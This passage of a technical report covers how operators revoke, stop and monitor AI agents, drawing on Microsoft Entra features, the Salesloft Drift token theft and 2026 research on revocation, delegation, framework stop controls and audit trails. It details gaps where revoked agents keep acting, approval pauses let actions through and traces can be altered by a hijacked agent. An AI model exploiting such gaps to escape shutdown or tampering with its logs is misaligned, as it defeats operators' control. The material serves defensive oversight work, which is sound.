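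For a wider stop, Microsoft provides templates for three access rules, which require a paid licence. One blocks tokens for agent identities, another blocks tokens for agents' user accounts, and the third stops people from signing in to agents. The company might need all three to stop the accounts-payable agent this way, because the agent can act in its own name, through its mailbox account or on the clerk's authority. Microsoft recommends the report-only trial even for a temporary hold during an incident, so a company that plans to use the rules in an emergency should run the trial well beforehand to avoid adding to the delay.

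Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may cause existing agents to start failing, and that some of its own products depend on these identities. It also warns that blocking them could push teams to build agents under ordinary application identities, which would make the agents harder to tell apart from other software.

All these measures stop Entra from issuing tokens, but Microsoft's instructions do not mention the tokens that an agent already has. Microsoft says that a new access rule can take up to a day to reach services that keep their own copies of the rules, such as Exchange and SharePoint, though it has cut this to two hours in some cases. Entra can notify services immediately when an account is disabled, so if a single agent is misbehaving, disabling its record is probably a better first move than writing a rule.

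Restoring access also takes time. When an administrator disables a user's account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. These figures are for people's accounts, but an operator who suspends an agent by mistake should expect some delay too.

### Does continuous evaluation cover agents?

Microsoft first built continuous evaluation for people's accounts, and its *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a narrower version for software. This version works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and other data in Microsoft's cloud. It covers the service principals (Entra's records for applications) of line-of-business applications, but not managed identities. Entra sends an event when an administrator disables or deletes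 the service principal, or when Entra's risk detection rates it as high risk. As with people's accounts, the client has to request a token with the special field.

The documentation doesn't mention agent identities. Entra logs a new agent identity as the creation of a service principal, which suggests that the same mechanism might apply. But an agent identity may not count as a line-of-business application. The exclusion of managed identities probably doesn't settle the question, because the runtime uses a managed identity only to authenticate to Entra and then receives a token for the agent identity.

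An operator should assume that agent identities lack this protection until a test shows otherwise. To test this, the operator can create a harmless agent that reads from Graph and check its entry in Entra's sign-in logs, which record whether a token has the special field. The operator can then disable the agent and time how long its requests take to fail.

For the accounts-payable agent, the answer makes little difference. Its payments go to a service outside Microsoft, and Insinuator reports that Microsoft offers no public interface for outside services to receive the events. Microsoft's network product Global Secure Access gives some indirect protection to services a company places behind it. Without that protection, a payments service that checks only the token will accept the token until 11:00.

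Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* describes a command that marks a service principal as compromised. Entra treats this as a revocation event, but the revocation works only if the tokens have the right field. Michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports a test using Graph Explorer, a web tool that sends requests to Graph for a signed-in user. Blocking the user eventually stopped the token from working, but deleting the tool's service principal did not.

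That was one informal test, and Microsoft may have changed the system since. Still, it raises a question about agents that act for people, because their tokens also have the person as the subject. Disabling such an agent should stop it from getting new tokens, but cutting off its existing tokens may depend on events tied to the person's account. Operators who test revocation should test delegated tokens separately.

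### How fast it is in practice

In September 2026, ERNW published its tests of how many Microsoft services support continuous evaluation and how quickly it works.

To measure coverage, the testers signed in through five Microsoft client programs with broad access and ran a script that requested a token with the special field for each Microsoft service on a public list. Entra returned tokens for 780 services, but the testers could not inspect 40 of these because of encryption. The field was present for 33 of the other 740 services, or about 4.5%.

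The count understates coverage for an office worker, since Exchange, SharePoint and Teams are among the 33 and many of the other services are probably obscure. Coverage is worse for an agent that manages cloud systems. Insinuator found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, in Azure Storage, or in Azure Resource Manager, which programs use to create and delete cloud resources.

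Microsoft has added services gradually. *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps* (Wong, 2025) announced support in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software developers, in August 2025. Access tokens there had been valid for up to an hour. In a November update, Wong wrote that only some customers had the feature and the rest would get it by mid-December.

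The testers measured speed at the four services that Microsoft's main documentation names. They triggered each documented event three times at each service and sent a request every 10 seconds until the service refused one. At SharePoint and Teams, most revocations took 10 to 40 seconds. Revocation at Exchange often took up to 5 minutes, even when an administrator had explicitly revoked the user's tokens. At Graph, revocation after the same event could take a few seconds in one run and several minutes in the next. Rules about permitted networks took effect immediately in every measurement.

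Three measurements per case are too few for a reliable average, and Insinuator presents them only as a guide. They are consistent with Microsoft's warning that an event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. The tests involved people's accounts, so they do not show how quickly a disabled agent loses access. The erratic results at Graph are the most relevant to agents, because Graph is the only service for which Microsoft supports the feature for software identities.

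Without the feature, a token may still stop working early, but an operator can't count on it. Fabian Bader, a Microsoft specialist who ran a single series of measurements on Graph before ERNW, found that deleting or disabling an account sometimes invalidated ordinary tokens too.

Continuous evaluation also allows tokens to last much longer, up to 28 hours in Microsoft's design, because events are supposed to replace expiry as the main safeguard. Of the 33 services that supported the feature, 7 issued longer-lived tokens. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without affecting security, which would be true if every important change produced an event and every event arrived promptly. If an event fails to arrive, a long-lived token is less safe than an ordinary one because it stays valid longer.

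Microsoft's list of events does not include removing a role or a group membership, and ERNW did not test what happens in that case. If an operator removes one permission and leaves the agent running, an existing token may still carry the old permission. Protection also depends on the client requesting it. For people's accounts, administrators can bring the 28 hours back down to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

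### Calculating the exposure window

These delays are only the last part of the exposure window, which also includes the time before the operator acts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + the smaller of (remaining token life) and (delivery delay + caching time)

Detection time runs from the start of the unwanted activity until a person notices it or a monitoring program flags it. Decision time runs from then until the operator revokes the agent. Delivery delay is the time the revocation takes to reach the enforcement point, and caching time is how long the enforcement point keeps using an older answer. The formula takes the smaller figure because the token stops working when it expires or when the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first.

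With a self-contained token and no event messages, the revocation never reaches the gateway, so the agent keeps its access until the token expires. With a reference token, the delivery delay is almost zero, and caching time accounts for most of the wait. The formula assumes that the operator also stops the agent from getting new tokens, since otherwise it could renew its access. The formula covers one token at one enforcement point. If there are several gateways, the agent can get requests through until the slowest one blocks it.

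Suppose the agent makes one payment every two seconds, each for the €5,000 that its grant allows. After the operator has revoked it, the company could still make the following payments:

| Delay after revocation | Example | Further payments | Further amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | an event message to a fast service | up to 15 | €75,000 |
| 5 minutes | an event message to a slow service | up to 150 | €750,000 |
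| 1 hour | a new one-hour token and no event message | up to 1,800 | €9 million |
| 28 hours | a new 28-hour token and an event that never arrives | up to 50,400 | €252 million |

A daily limit on the agent's total payments would keep these sums down however long the revocation took.

The accounts-payable agent's 80-minute exposure window consisted of 30 minutes of detection time and 50 minutes of remaining token life. If an event message had reached the gateway in 30 seconds, the window would have been 30 minutes and 30 seconds. At one payment every two seconds, the agent would still have made 900 payments before the accountant noticed and at most 15 after the operator acted, so the company would then gain much more from faster detection than from even faster delivery.

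Staff may take longer to decide to stop an agent if they don't know what else will break. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, Anthony (2026) reports that ServiceNow, a business-software company, argues that operators should use different levels of containment depending on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports.

Restricting an agent instead of disabling it could speed up the decision to act, because a clerk can more easily justify requiring approval for every payment than shutting down accounts payable. It could also slow the decision if staff have to investigate the business process first. The company should therefore agree on the steps in advance and check how quickly each one takes effect, because removing one permission may take longer than disabling the whole agent.

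### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

A large theft in August 2025 shows how much detection time can matter. Drift, an AI-powered sales assistant from Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for the Salesforce accounts where many of its customers kept their customer records. Intruders stole the tokens and used them to copy data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the misuse began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Larsen, an analyst at Google, said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*).

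People used the assistant's credentials from elsewhere and the assistant itself did not misbehave, but the same calculation applies. The period from 8 to 20 August is twelve days, or 288 hours. The dates do not show when Salesloft first noticed the theft, so it is unclear how much of that time went to detecting it and how much to deciding to revoke the tokens. Even if the tokens had stayed valid for a full hour after that decision, the hour would have been about a third of one percent of the total, so faster event messages would have made almost no difference.

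Salesloft might have been able to prevent the theft. McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that the intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. The first known misuse came in August, at least five weeks after that intrusion.

The mass revocation also seems to have missed some tokens. On 9 August, an intruder used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens, about 19 days after the misuse and eight days after the mass revocation.

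Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the other credentials in the copied records. The intruders had searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, all of which could keep working until their owners replaced them. Larsen and colleagues urged the affected organisations to search their own records for such secrets and replace them immediately. The intruders had deleted their query jobs but left the logs intact, so the organisations could still investigate what had happened.

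## How can an operator know that a revoked agent's work has stopped?

Suppose the company now has eight gateways in front of its services, and each keeps its own copy of the accounts-payable agent's permissions. When the operator disables the agent, the identity provider sends a message to two relay programs, called receivers. Each receiver passes the message on to four gateways. Both receivers confirm that they got the message, and the console shows the agent as revoked. But if one receiver has lost its connection to its four gateways, those gateways will keep letting the agent's payments through.

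Research on how to detect whether a revoked agent's work has stopped is new. The main papers date from June to October 2026, and most test their authors' own designs.

### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
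| C1 | The sender has put a signed message in a durable queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the message and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway on the list has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden call through those gateways has taken effect during a fixed period afterwards |

A revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. Stages C1 to C3 help an operator find a message that got stuck, but they aren't part of this test. The evidence for C5 has to come from the service behind the gateway, such as the payments service's own list of transactions, because a gateway's report that it refused a payment doesn't prove that no money moved.

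The paper proves that evidence ending at C3 cannot establish that a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to that stage but different outcomes. In the first, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the second, a receiver stores the message but fails to pass it on, and one payment goes through. A rule that uses only the records up to C3 must give the same result for both, so it either wrongly reports the second as complete or fails to confirm the first.

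The proof applies to any product unless the operator has later evidence or a stronger guarantee about the gateways, such as a guarantee that each one refuses all requests once it loses contact with its receiver. Token expiry still limits how long a revoked agent's access can last.

Liu and colleagues turned the six stages into a monitoring program. The operator first sets the list of gateways, the calls to watch and the length of the observation period. The program then joins the gateways' receipts with the services' records and reports the revocation as complete, partial, indeterminate or violated, and a late receipt does not change a finding of violation.

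They compared this program with two simpler rules on eight scripted cases, only one of which was complete. The rule that stopped at C3 marked all eight complete, and the rule that stopped at C4 marked six complete because it didn't check for missing evidence or for payments that had gone through anyway. The program classified all eight correctly. The same team wrote the cases and the program, so the comparison shows what each simple rule misses but doesn't measure the program's accuracy in ordinary use.

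Even without this software, an operator can apply the main idea by using a console that shows "7 of 8 gateways confirmed", which is more useful than one that shows "revoked". The list of gateways must be complete, though, because neither the console nor the monitoring program can detect calls through an unregistered gateway.

### A message that reached only half the gateways

Liu and colleagues set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud to test what happens when a receiver cannot pass on a revocation. Eight were gateways, and the others included two receivers, a file service, a database and Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. A test program sent 225 calls to the gateways. Each call that got through created a file or a database row, so the researchers could count the effects at the services without relying on the gateways' reports.

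Each of the experiment's 30 rounds included normal delivery, a fault and a recovery. For the fault, the testers blocked only the connection from the second receiver to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach that receiver, which acknowledged and stored the revocation, but all 112 calls assigned to its gateways took effect in every round. The first receiver's gateways refused the other 113 calls. None of the 225 calls took effect under normal delivery or after the testers removed the block.

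Just under half of the calls got through because the testers had assigned four of the eight gateways, and 112 of the 225 calls, to the second receiver before they began. If that receiver had served only one gateway, the share would have been about an eighth, so the share is not a failure rate. The experiment shows what happens when a connection breaks, but not how often connections break. The team repeated all 30 rounds on a second set of machines and got identical counts, which shows that the set-up behaves consistently but is not an independent replication.

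The calls in that experiment were fixed in advance, but a real agent reacts to refusals, so the team also tested a live agent. It used GPT-4.1-mini to work on ten file and database tasks. After the agent's first tool call, the testers ended its session at Keycloak and waited for the receivers to verify the revocation. They ran each task twice with normal delivery and twice with the last delivery step missing.

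Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls over 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused them all, and nothing took effect. Under the fault, it made 344 further calls over 18 runs. All of them got through, and they produced 145 effects. An agent that keeps getting refusals soon stops trying, which probably explains much of the difference in the number of calls. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 tasks across all conditions, so most of its changes to files and databases came from unsuccessful attempts.

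Letting receivers fetch messages from Keycloak as a second delivery channel may not solve the problem. Fetching worked in a separate test, but once a receiver had acknowledged a message, Keycloak treated it as delivered and the receiver could no longer fetch it. A repair has to start from the missing gateway receipts or use an independent record of revocations that gateways can read.

Liu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 gateways to compare such repairs. When a fifth of the gateways missed the original message, there were about 50 wrongly accepted calls per gateway with regular log checks and fewer than one with a repair path. When half missed it, the repair path still worked but exceeded the message limit the team had set in advance, which the paper reports as a failure.

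### When two departments share a sub-agent

So far the operator has wanted to stop one agent completely. Delegation makes it harder to decide which agents should stop. Suppose the personnel department has an expenses agent that also uses the currency-conversion sub-agent. The sub-agent in turn gets its exchange rates from a fourth agent. The delegations are:

- company to accounts-payable agent, and company to expenses agent
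- accounts-payable agent to conversion agent
- expenses agent to conversion agent
- conversion agent to rates agent

After the payments to the wrong supplier, finance withdraws its delegation to the conversion agent. If the system revokes the conversion agent and everything below it, the personnel department can no longer process foreign expenses. If the system revokes only the link between the accounts-payable agent and the conversion agent, the other delegation remains valid and the expenses agent can keep working.

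Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for this. An agent should lose its authority if every chain of delegation that reached it used the withdrawn link. In other words:

agents to revoke = agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents still reachable afterwards

All four agents are still reachable after finance withdraws its delegation. The conversion agent is reachable through the expenses agent, and the rates agent through the conversion agent. The rule therefore revokes no agent, although the accounts-payable agent can no longer use the withdrawn link. If the personnel department had never delegated anything to the conversion agent, withdrawing finance's link would have revoked both the conversion agent and the rates agent.

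The rule is easy to apply wrongly when several withdrawals arrive together. Suppose both departments withdraw their delegations after a security alert. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds that the conversion agent still has the other link, so it revokes nothing. It should remove both links first and then check which agents are still reachable. In tests on randomly generated networks, checking withdrawals separately failed to revoke at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. Operators are especially likely to withdraw several delegations at once during an incident, when a missed agent could do the most harm.

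A different error occurs when another company runs the rates agent, because a revocation that follows only the first company's register will miss it. In VERA's tests, such revocations missed agents in all 880 cases where the correct revocation crossed an organisational boundary.

VERA tests the rule on its own workflows, built in LangGraph, a widely used framework for writing agents. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid delegation. Revoking only the link preserved the agent every time, while revoking the whole branch stopped it every time. The definitions guarantee this result, because the branch always includes the shared agent. The test still shows that software can extract the delegations from running workflows and check signed records of them.

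It is less clear how often companies will need the rule. Shared agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, but the researchers designed these themselves. They also extracted 18 workflows without loops from 28 open-source LangGraph applications, and 8 of these workflows had a component with more than one parent. The sample is small and comes from program code rather than actual delegations, but it suggests that sharing is fairly common.

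The rule works only if any one valid chain of delegation is enough. If company policy requires both departments to approve the conversion agent, the agent should stop when either one withdraws approval. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. VERA could determine which agents should lose authority, and the six-stage check could then establish whether the gateways had enforced that decision. The two proposals fit together partly because Lifei Liu and Haoran Yu worked on both, so neither is independent support for the other.

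Even when the rule gives the right answer, the conversion agent may still have queued jobs that the accounts-payable agent sent before the withdrawal. The expenses agent's delegation keeps the conversion agent running, but that doesn't mean those jobs should run.

### Cancelling work that has already left the agent

An operator can ask the service that holds a job to cancel it, but the request does not guarantee that the work has stopped. This is true in both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that this is unavoidable because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop the work when the request arrives. A reply of "cancelled" may mean only that the service accepted the request or tried to carry it out.

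In the paper's example, the service acknowledges the cancellation, the identity provider revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. Even then, a message still in another service's queue can turn a reservation into a completed transaction.

Zhu and Wang propose a stricter condition called root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, such as finance's grant to the accounts-payable agent. The root is quiescent when it cannot cause any new effect at a listed set of services, and when the records account for what those services had already accepted under it. Work under other roots can continue, so the expenses agent doesn't need to stop.

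Suppose finance withdraws its grant at 10:10. The procedure then works as follows:

1. **The cut.** A central ledger retires the current version of the grant. From then on, nobody can use it to issue or delegate authority. The same ledger entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages in transit.
2. **The barrier at each service.** The payments service learns of the cut and installs a barrier at 10:12. It refuses any later request under the retired grant. If it accepted a payment at 10:11, it writes a receipt showing that the payment came before the barrier.
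3. **The accounting for messages.** A conversion job that left the accounts-payable agent at 10:09 has a unique number. The records must show that a listed service accepted it, that a barrier refused it, or that it expired. If a service accepted it, that service must also account for the resulting work.
4. **The treatment of shared work.** A job may continue under the expenses agent's grant only if that grant was already sufficient for the job and the system makes a fresh decision to allow it. The job cannot become any broader in the process. Otherwise it has to end.
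5. **The verdict.** A separate program checks the evidence from all the services.

The numbers in step 3 are necessary because two services' reports can both be accurate and still miss a message. The accounts-payable service may report an empty outbox just before it sends a job, and the conversion service may report an empty inbox just before the job arrives. Counting messages isn't enough either, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

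The checking program can return three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and the retired grant can cause nothing new. "Not quiescent" means that the program found something specific that rules this out, such as a job still in a queue. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. If the program finds an open job and also lacks some evidence, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the job alone rules out quiescence. An indeterminate verdict can change to "quiescent" only if there is new evidence, however long the operator waits.

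Quiescence does not undo anything, so the payment from 10:11 remains valid. The barrier will stop a transfer scheduled for tomorrow only if the payments service checks the agent's authority again before sending the money. If the service made its final decision when it accepted the instruction, the transfer can proceed even though the verdict is "quiescent", but the operator will have a receipt that identifies the transfer.

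### What quiescence assumes

Zhu and Wang state eleven assumptions. Nine are necessary for a "quiescent" verdict to be reliable:

- All new authority under the grant must pass through the central ledger, which must retire the grant and fix the lists in one step.
- The list must cover every service and message channel that the retired grant could use.
- Each service must be able to install a barrier and report everything it accepted beforehand.
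- Every job must carry a record of the authority it relies on.
- Every message must have a unique number and a single recorded outcome.
- Moving a job to another grant must happen in one step and leave the job itself unchanged.
- Nobody can forge the records, and a crash cannot remove a barrier or reopen a finished job.

The other two assumptions concern whether the procedure finishes. Services must eventually respond, and the work to clear must be finite. If a service never responds, the system doesn't issue a false certificate, but the operator may never get a positive verdict.

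The company can probably meet most of these conditions inside its own systems, but meeting them at outside services will be harder. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service can neither list what it has accepted nor block what remains, no outside observer can always reach the correct yes-or-no answer. The verdict must then be "indeterminate". An operator who applied the scheme to today's banks, mail systems and online tools might see that verdict often. The operator would still learn from it which services to contact, whereas a green "stopped" label might be false.

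Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 scripted cases with no real outside services. In one group of cases, a worker had scheduled an action before the intervention. The action still took effect in the two cases that used cancellation alone and in the one that added a cut but no barrier. The service refused the action in the two cases that had both a cut and a barrier. It also refused late actions after a restart and late actions from a process that had started with an outdated copy of the records.

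All 17 outcomes were as expected. A separately written checking program confirmed them and rejected all 44 deliberately altered records. These results support the internal logic of the design. Whether a bank or a mail provider could supply the required barriers and receipts remains untested.

### What the stop features in agent frameworks do

Many developers don't have a central ledger or service barriers and rely on the controls in their agent framework. These usually let a person approve an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested such controls in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

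Khan tested the framework without an AI model, so a model's choices couldn't change the results. Khan wrote small workflows that always attempted the same actions, and recorded when each action took effect. Each result held in at least three computing environments. The assumptions in the table are Khan's reading of the features' names and documentation, and the vendors don't necessarily promise them.

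| Feature | What an operator would assume | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing takes effect until a person decides | In all five frameworks that ask before an action, another action in the same step took effect during the pause |
| Rejection | A rejected action does not happen | The rejection came too late for the other action |
| Resuming after a pause | The agent does not repeat finished work | LangGraph and LangGraph.js repeated an action from before the pause, while the other three frameworks tested did not |
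| Cancellation | Work in progress stops | In the five Python frameworks, tools on separate worker threads finished after the cancellation; in LangGraph.js, even ordinary asynchronous tools did |
| Time limit | Nothing takes effect after the deadline | Actions took effect late in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, and CrewAI kept the caller waiting until the late action had finished |

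CrewAI asks for human review only after an action, so the first two rows don't apply to it. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside. Two other frameworks behaved better. LlamaIndex Workflows had no late effects in the time-limit test, and OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt.

The approval result matters most for irreversible actions. Suppose the accounts-payable agent requests approval for a large payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier to confirm it. The framework pauses the payment but sends the email. If the clerk then rejects the payment, the supplier will already have the confirmation.

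Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A developer can therefore avoid the problem in LangGraph by making the email depend on the approval.

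How often this happens depends on the task. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to measure it, GPT-4o combined a sensitive action with a harmless one in 14 percent of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent. Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three tasks chosen because they tended to cause the problem. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. These were all the runs in which a model combined the actions, so it made no difference when the person decided.

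On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote, the models mostly looked things up first and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 groups of tool calls that Khan found with a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two sensitive actions in 9 of its 52 groups, while Claude never did. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that required two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and emailing a confirmation also requires two separate actions. Newer models may behave differently, but if they requested both actions at once, the framework still wouldn't hold back the second.

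Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from other users. Five concerned parallel approvals, six concerned repeated work after a pause or restart, and two concerned cancellation. None described an action taking effect while someone was deciding on another, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own tests. More outside evidence supports the repeated-work failure. Khan reported a LangGraph fault in which a crash during saving could make an agent repeat a completed action, and several other developers reproduced it on different computers.

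One possible remedy is to run agents on an engine that records each step and can resume reliably after a crash. Khan tested one such engine, Temporal. It did not repeat completed work, but an action in a parallel branch still took effect while approval was pending, and one type of tool kept running after a cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, so it is expected that some tools keep running. Tools that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped.

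Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that holds, releases or refuses each action. With SoundGate, no action took effect during the approval pause in the 1,200 live runs. In a small trial of 20 customer-service episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. These results depend on every action passing through SoundGate, and Khan designed both the tests and the remedy. Zhu and Wang accept the case for an outside gate, but treat it as a barrier at one point. An operator would still have to account for messages between services.

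### Removing access when a subtask ends

An operator has less to stop if the agent gives up each permission as soon as it no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that does this for coding agents.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to add an optional time limit to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it needs a second file, it requests access, and PORTICO grants it under a rule written in advance. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the access. The agent may remember the file's name, but it cannot open the file without a new grant. PORTICO relies on events such as a test result from a program that PORTICO itself started, rather than on the model's claim that it has finished.

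Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of revoking access by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never revoked them. Both completed all ten test runs. When the agent later tried to read a file from a finished subtask, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them. In a separate set of six scripted cases, the agent tried to write to a file after its access should have ended. PORTICO blocked all six writes, and the other version carried them out.

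The design nearly guarantees these results, since the two versions differed only in whether they removed access. It is more informative that removing access did not prevent the agent from finishing the ten runs. In other tests, on tasks from real software projects, agents completed all 42 runs when they kept their permissions but only 31 of 42 with PORTICO. Some runs failed because access ended too early, and others because the model did not request it again.

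The accounts-payable agent could use the same approach when it corrects a supplier's address. It would receive permission to edit the supplier register for that correction and lose it when the register confirmed the change. If the next invoice contained a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the agent could no longer use that permission to follow it. The company would need rules for granting and ending access, and a safe way to restore it when a correction took longer than expected.

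PORTICO could still fail to stop a call that it has already approved if access ends before the register makes the change. To prevent this, the system must either process the revocation and the change in strict order or check the permission again immediately before the change. The tests handled one request at a time, so they did not cover this case.

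## What can an operator see an agent doing?

In the invoice example, the accounts-payable agent paid the wrong supplier for half an hour before an accountant noticed. Each payment left entries in several systems, but no single system held enough to explain it. An operator has five main kinds of record to work with:

| Record | What the operator can learn from it | Who writes it | When it arrives | What is missing |
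|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which agents exist, what they may do and who is accountable | Administrators and the identity provider | When somebody registers or changes an agent | Everything the agent has done |
| Sign-in log | Which agent asked for a token, and for which service | The identity provider | Soon after each token request | What the agent did with the token |
| Administrative log | Who created, changed or disabled an agent | The identity provider | Soon after each change | The agent's ordinary work |
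| Access log | Which requests reached a service, and with what result | The service, or the gateway in front of it | With each request, though another company may hold the log | Requests to other services, and the reasons for any of them |
| Trace | Which steps the agent took, and in what order | The agent's runtime | Usually as each step ends | Steps that the runtime did not record |

These are only the delays before a record exists. It can take much longer for anybody to read it.

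### The inventory of agents and owners

Entra's inventory shows each agent's name, status, permissions, owners and sponsors. According to Microsoft, anyone with an account in the organisation can view it without an administrator role. So the accountant could have looked up ap-agent-02 at 10:10 and phoned its sponsor.

If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. This keeps the sponsor field filled, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. Microsoft is testing policies that could help. Entra Diff reports that they can require each agent to be reconfirmed periodically and to have a minimum number of sponsors.

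An agent can also be in the directory without being listed as an agent. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents, registered some agents as ordinary applications. Microsoft notes that these records may have a tag identifying them as agents, but Entra treats them like any other application. The inventory also omits agents that nobody registered.

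The inventory shows only the current state, so to find out what the agent was allowed to do on an earlier date, the operator has to work backwards through the administrative log.

### Agents that look like people in Entra's logs

When Microsoft added agents to Entra, it kept its existing log categories for applications and users. If an administrator creates an agent identity, the administrative log shows "Add service principal", the same entry as for an ordinary application. A new blueprint appears as "Add application", and a new user account for an agent appears as "Add user", the same entry as for a person.

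To tell these entries apart, an administrator has to check the agentType field, which Microsoft added to the log format. Another new field identifies the agent's blueprint. A script that reads the log through Microsoft Graph receives two of the agentType values only if its request includes a special header. One of these values marks agents' user accounts, so a script without the header can miss the agents that most resemble people.

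Microsoft's FAQ about agent identities contradicts this. It says the administrative log does not distinguish agents by default, and advises administrators to look up each identifier in the directory. The FAQ is probably out of date, because the page about logs describes the field in detail and presents it as a change to the format.

Sign-ins are harder to follow because Entra keeps four sign-in logs, one each for people signing in themselves, programs signing in for a person, applications, and managed identities. An agent can act on a person's authority or on its own, so its sign-ins may be in any of the four. An administrator can find them with the console's "Is Agent" filter. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that alerts a company wrote before it had agents don't recognise the new agent types.

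A sign-in log also doesn't record each action an agent takes. The accounts-payable agent's one-hour token from 10:00 produced a single entry, however many payments the agent made with it. Entra can analyse sign-ins afterwards for six kinds of unusual behaviour, including a sudden rise in sign-ins and attempts to reach unfamiliar resources. It would probably not have flagged the agent's wrong payments, because the agent used its normal service at its normal rate.

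To see what the agent did with a token, the operator needs the access log of the service it called. Microsoft Graph's log records a request from an agent identity as an application's request, and a request from an agent's user account as a user's. If the accounts-payable agent reads an email through its own mailbox account, for example, the log shows a user reading email. To tell that this user is an agent, the operator has to copy the user's identifier from that entry, search for it in the sign-in logs, and check the agent type there. Microsoft recommends joining the two logs this way.

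The join works only while both records exist. Entra keeps sign-in records for 30 days, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025). After that, an operator who has not exported them must look up the account in the directory, which may fail if somebody has deleted the account. A company that wants to investigate older incidents should copy the logs to its own storage from the start.

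### Traces of the agent's own steps

A trace can show what the agent read and tried before it asked to pay someone, which none of these logs shows. It is a record of one run, made up of spans that each cover a single operation from start to end. One span might cover the whole payment run, with smaller spans inside it for each model call and tool use.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring software, has conventions for naming agent operations and their details. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as creating an agent, invoking one, calling a model and executing a tool. A span, the record of one operation, can contain the agent's identifier, the conversation it belongs to, the model's name and the amount of text the model processed.

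The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development" and has moved them to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, reported in August 2026 that the label remained after the move. Software that follows an older version is supposed to keep using it unless a developer switches it, so two agents in one company may produce traces with different field names. TrueFoundry, which has an interest in selling a remedy, points out that two teams can follow OpenTelemetry's format and still disagree about what a model call means.

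The agent's identifier is more likely to cause trouble. The conventions require it only where it applies, and they don't require it to match the one in the company's directory. OpenTelemetry's example begins with "asst_", which looks like an identifier from a model provider. If the accounts-payable agent's traces use an identifier like that, searching them for ap-agent-02 will find nothing. The developer has to make the runtime record the directory's identifier as well.

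A trace is also only as reliable as the runtime that writes it. A developer may have forgotten to record one of the tools, and a hijacked agent with access to the trace files could alter them. One of NIST's open questions, listed by Booth and colleagues, is how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. The runtime can reduce the risk of tampering by immediately sending each span to a store that it cannot edit. This protects the spans already received, but the operator still can't be sure that the runtime sent everything. An access log is a useful check because a different program writes it.

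### Reconstructing one wrong payment

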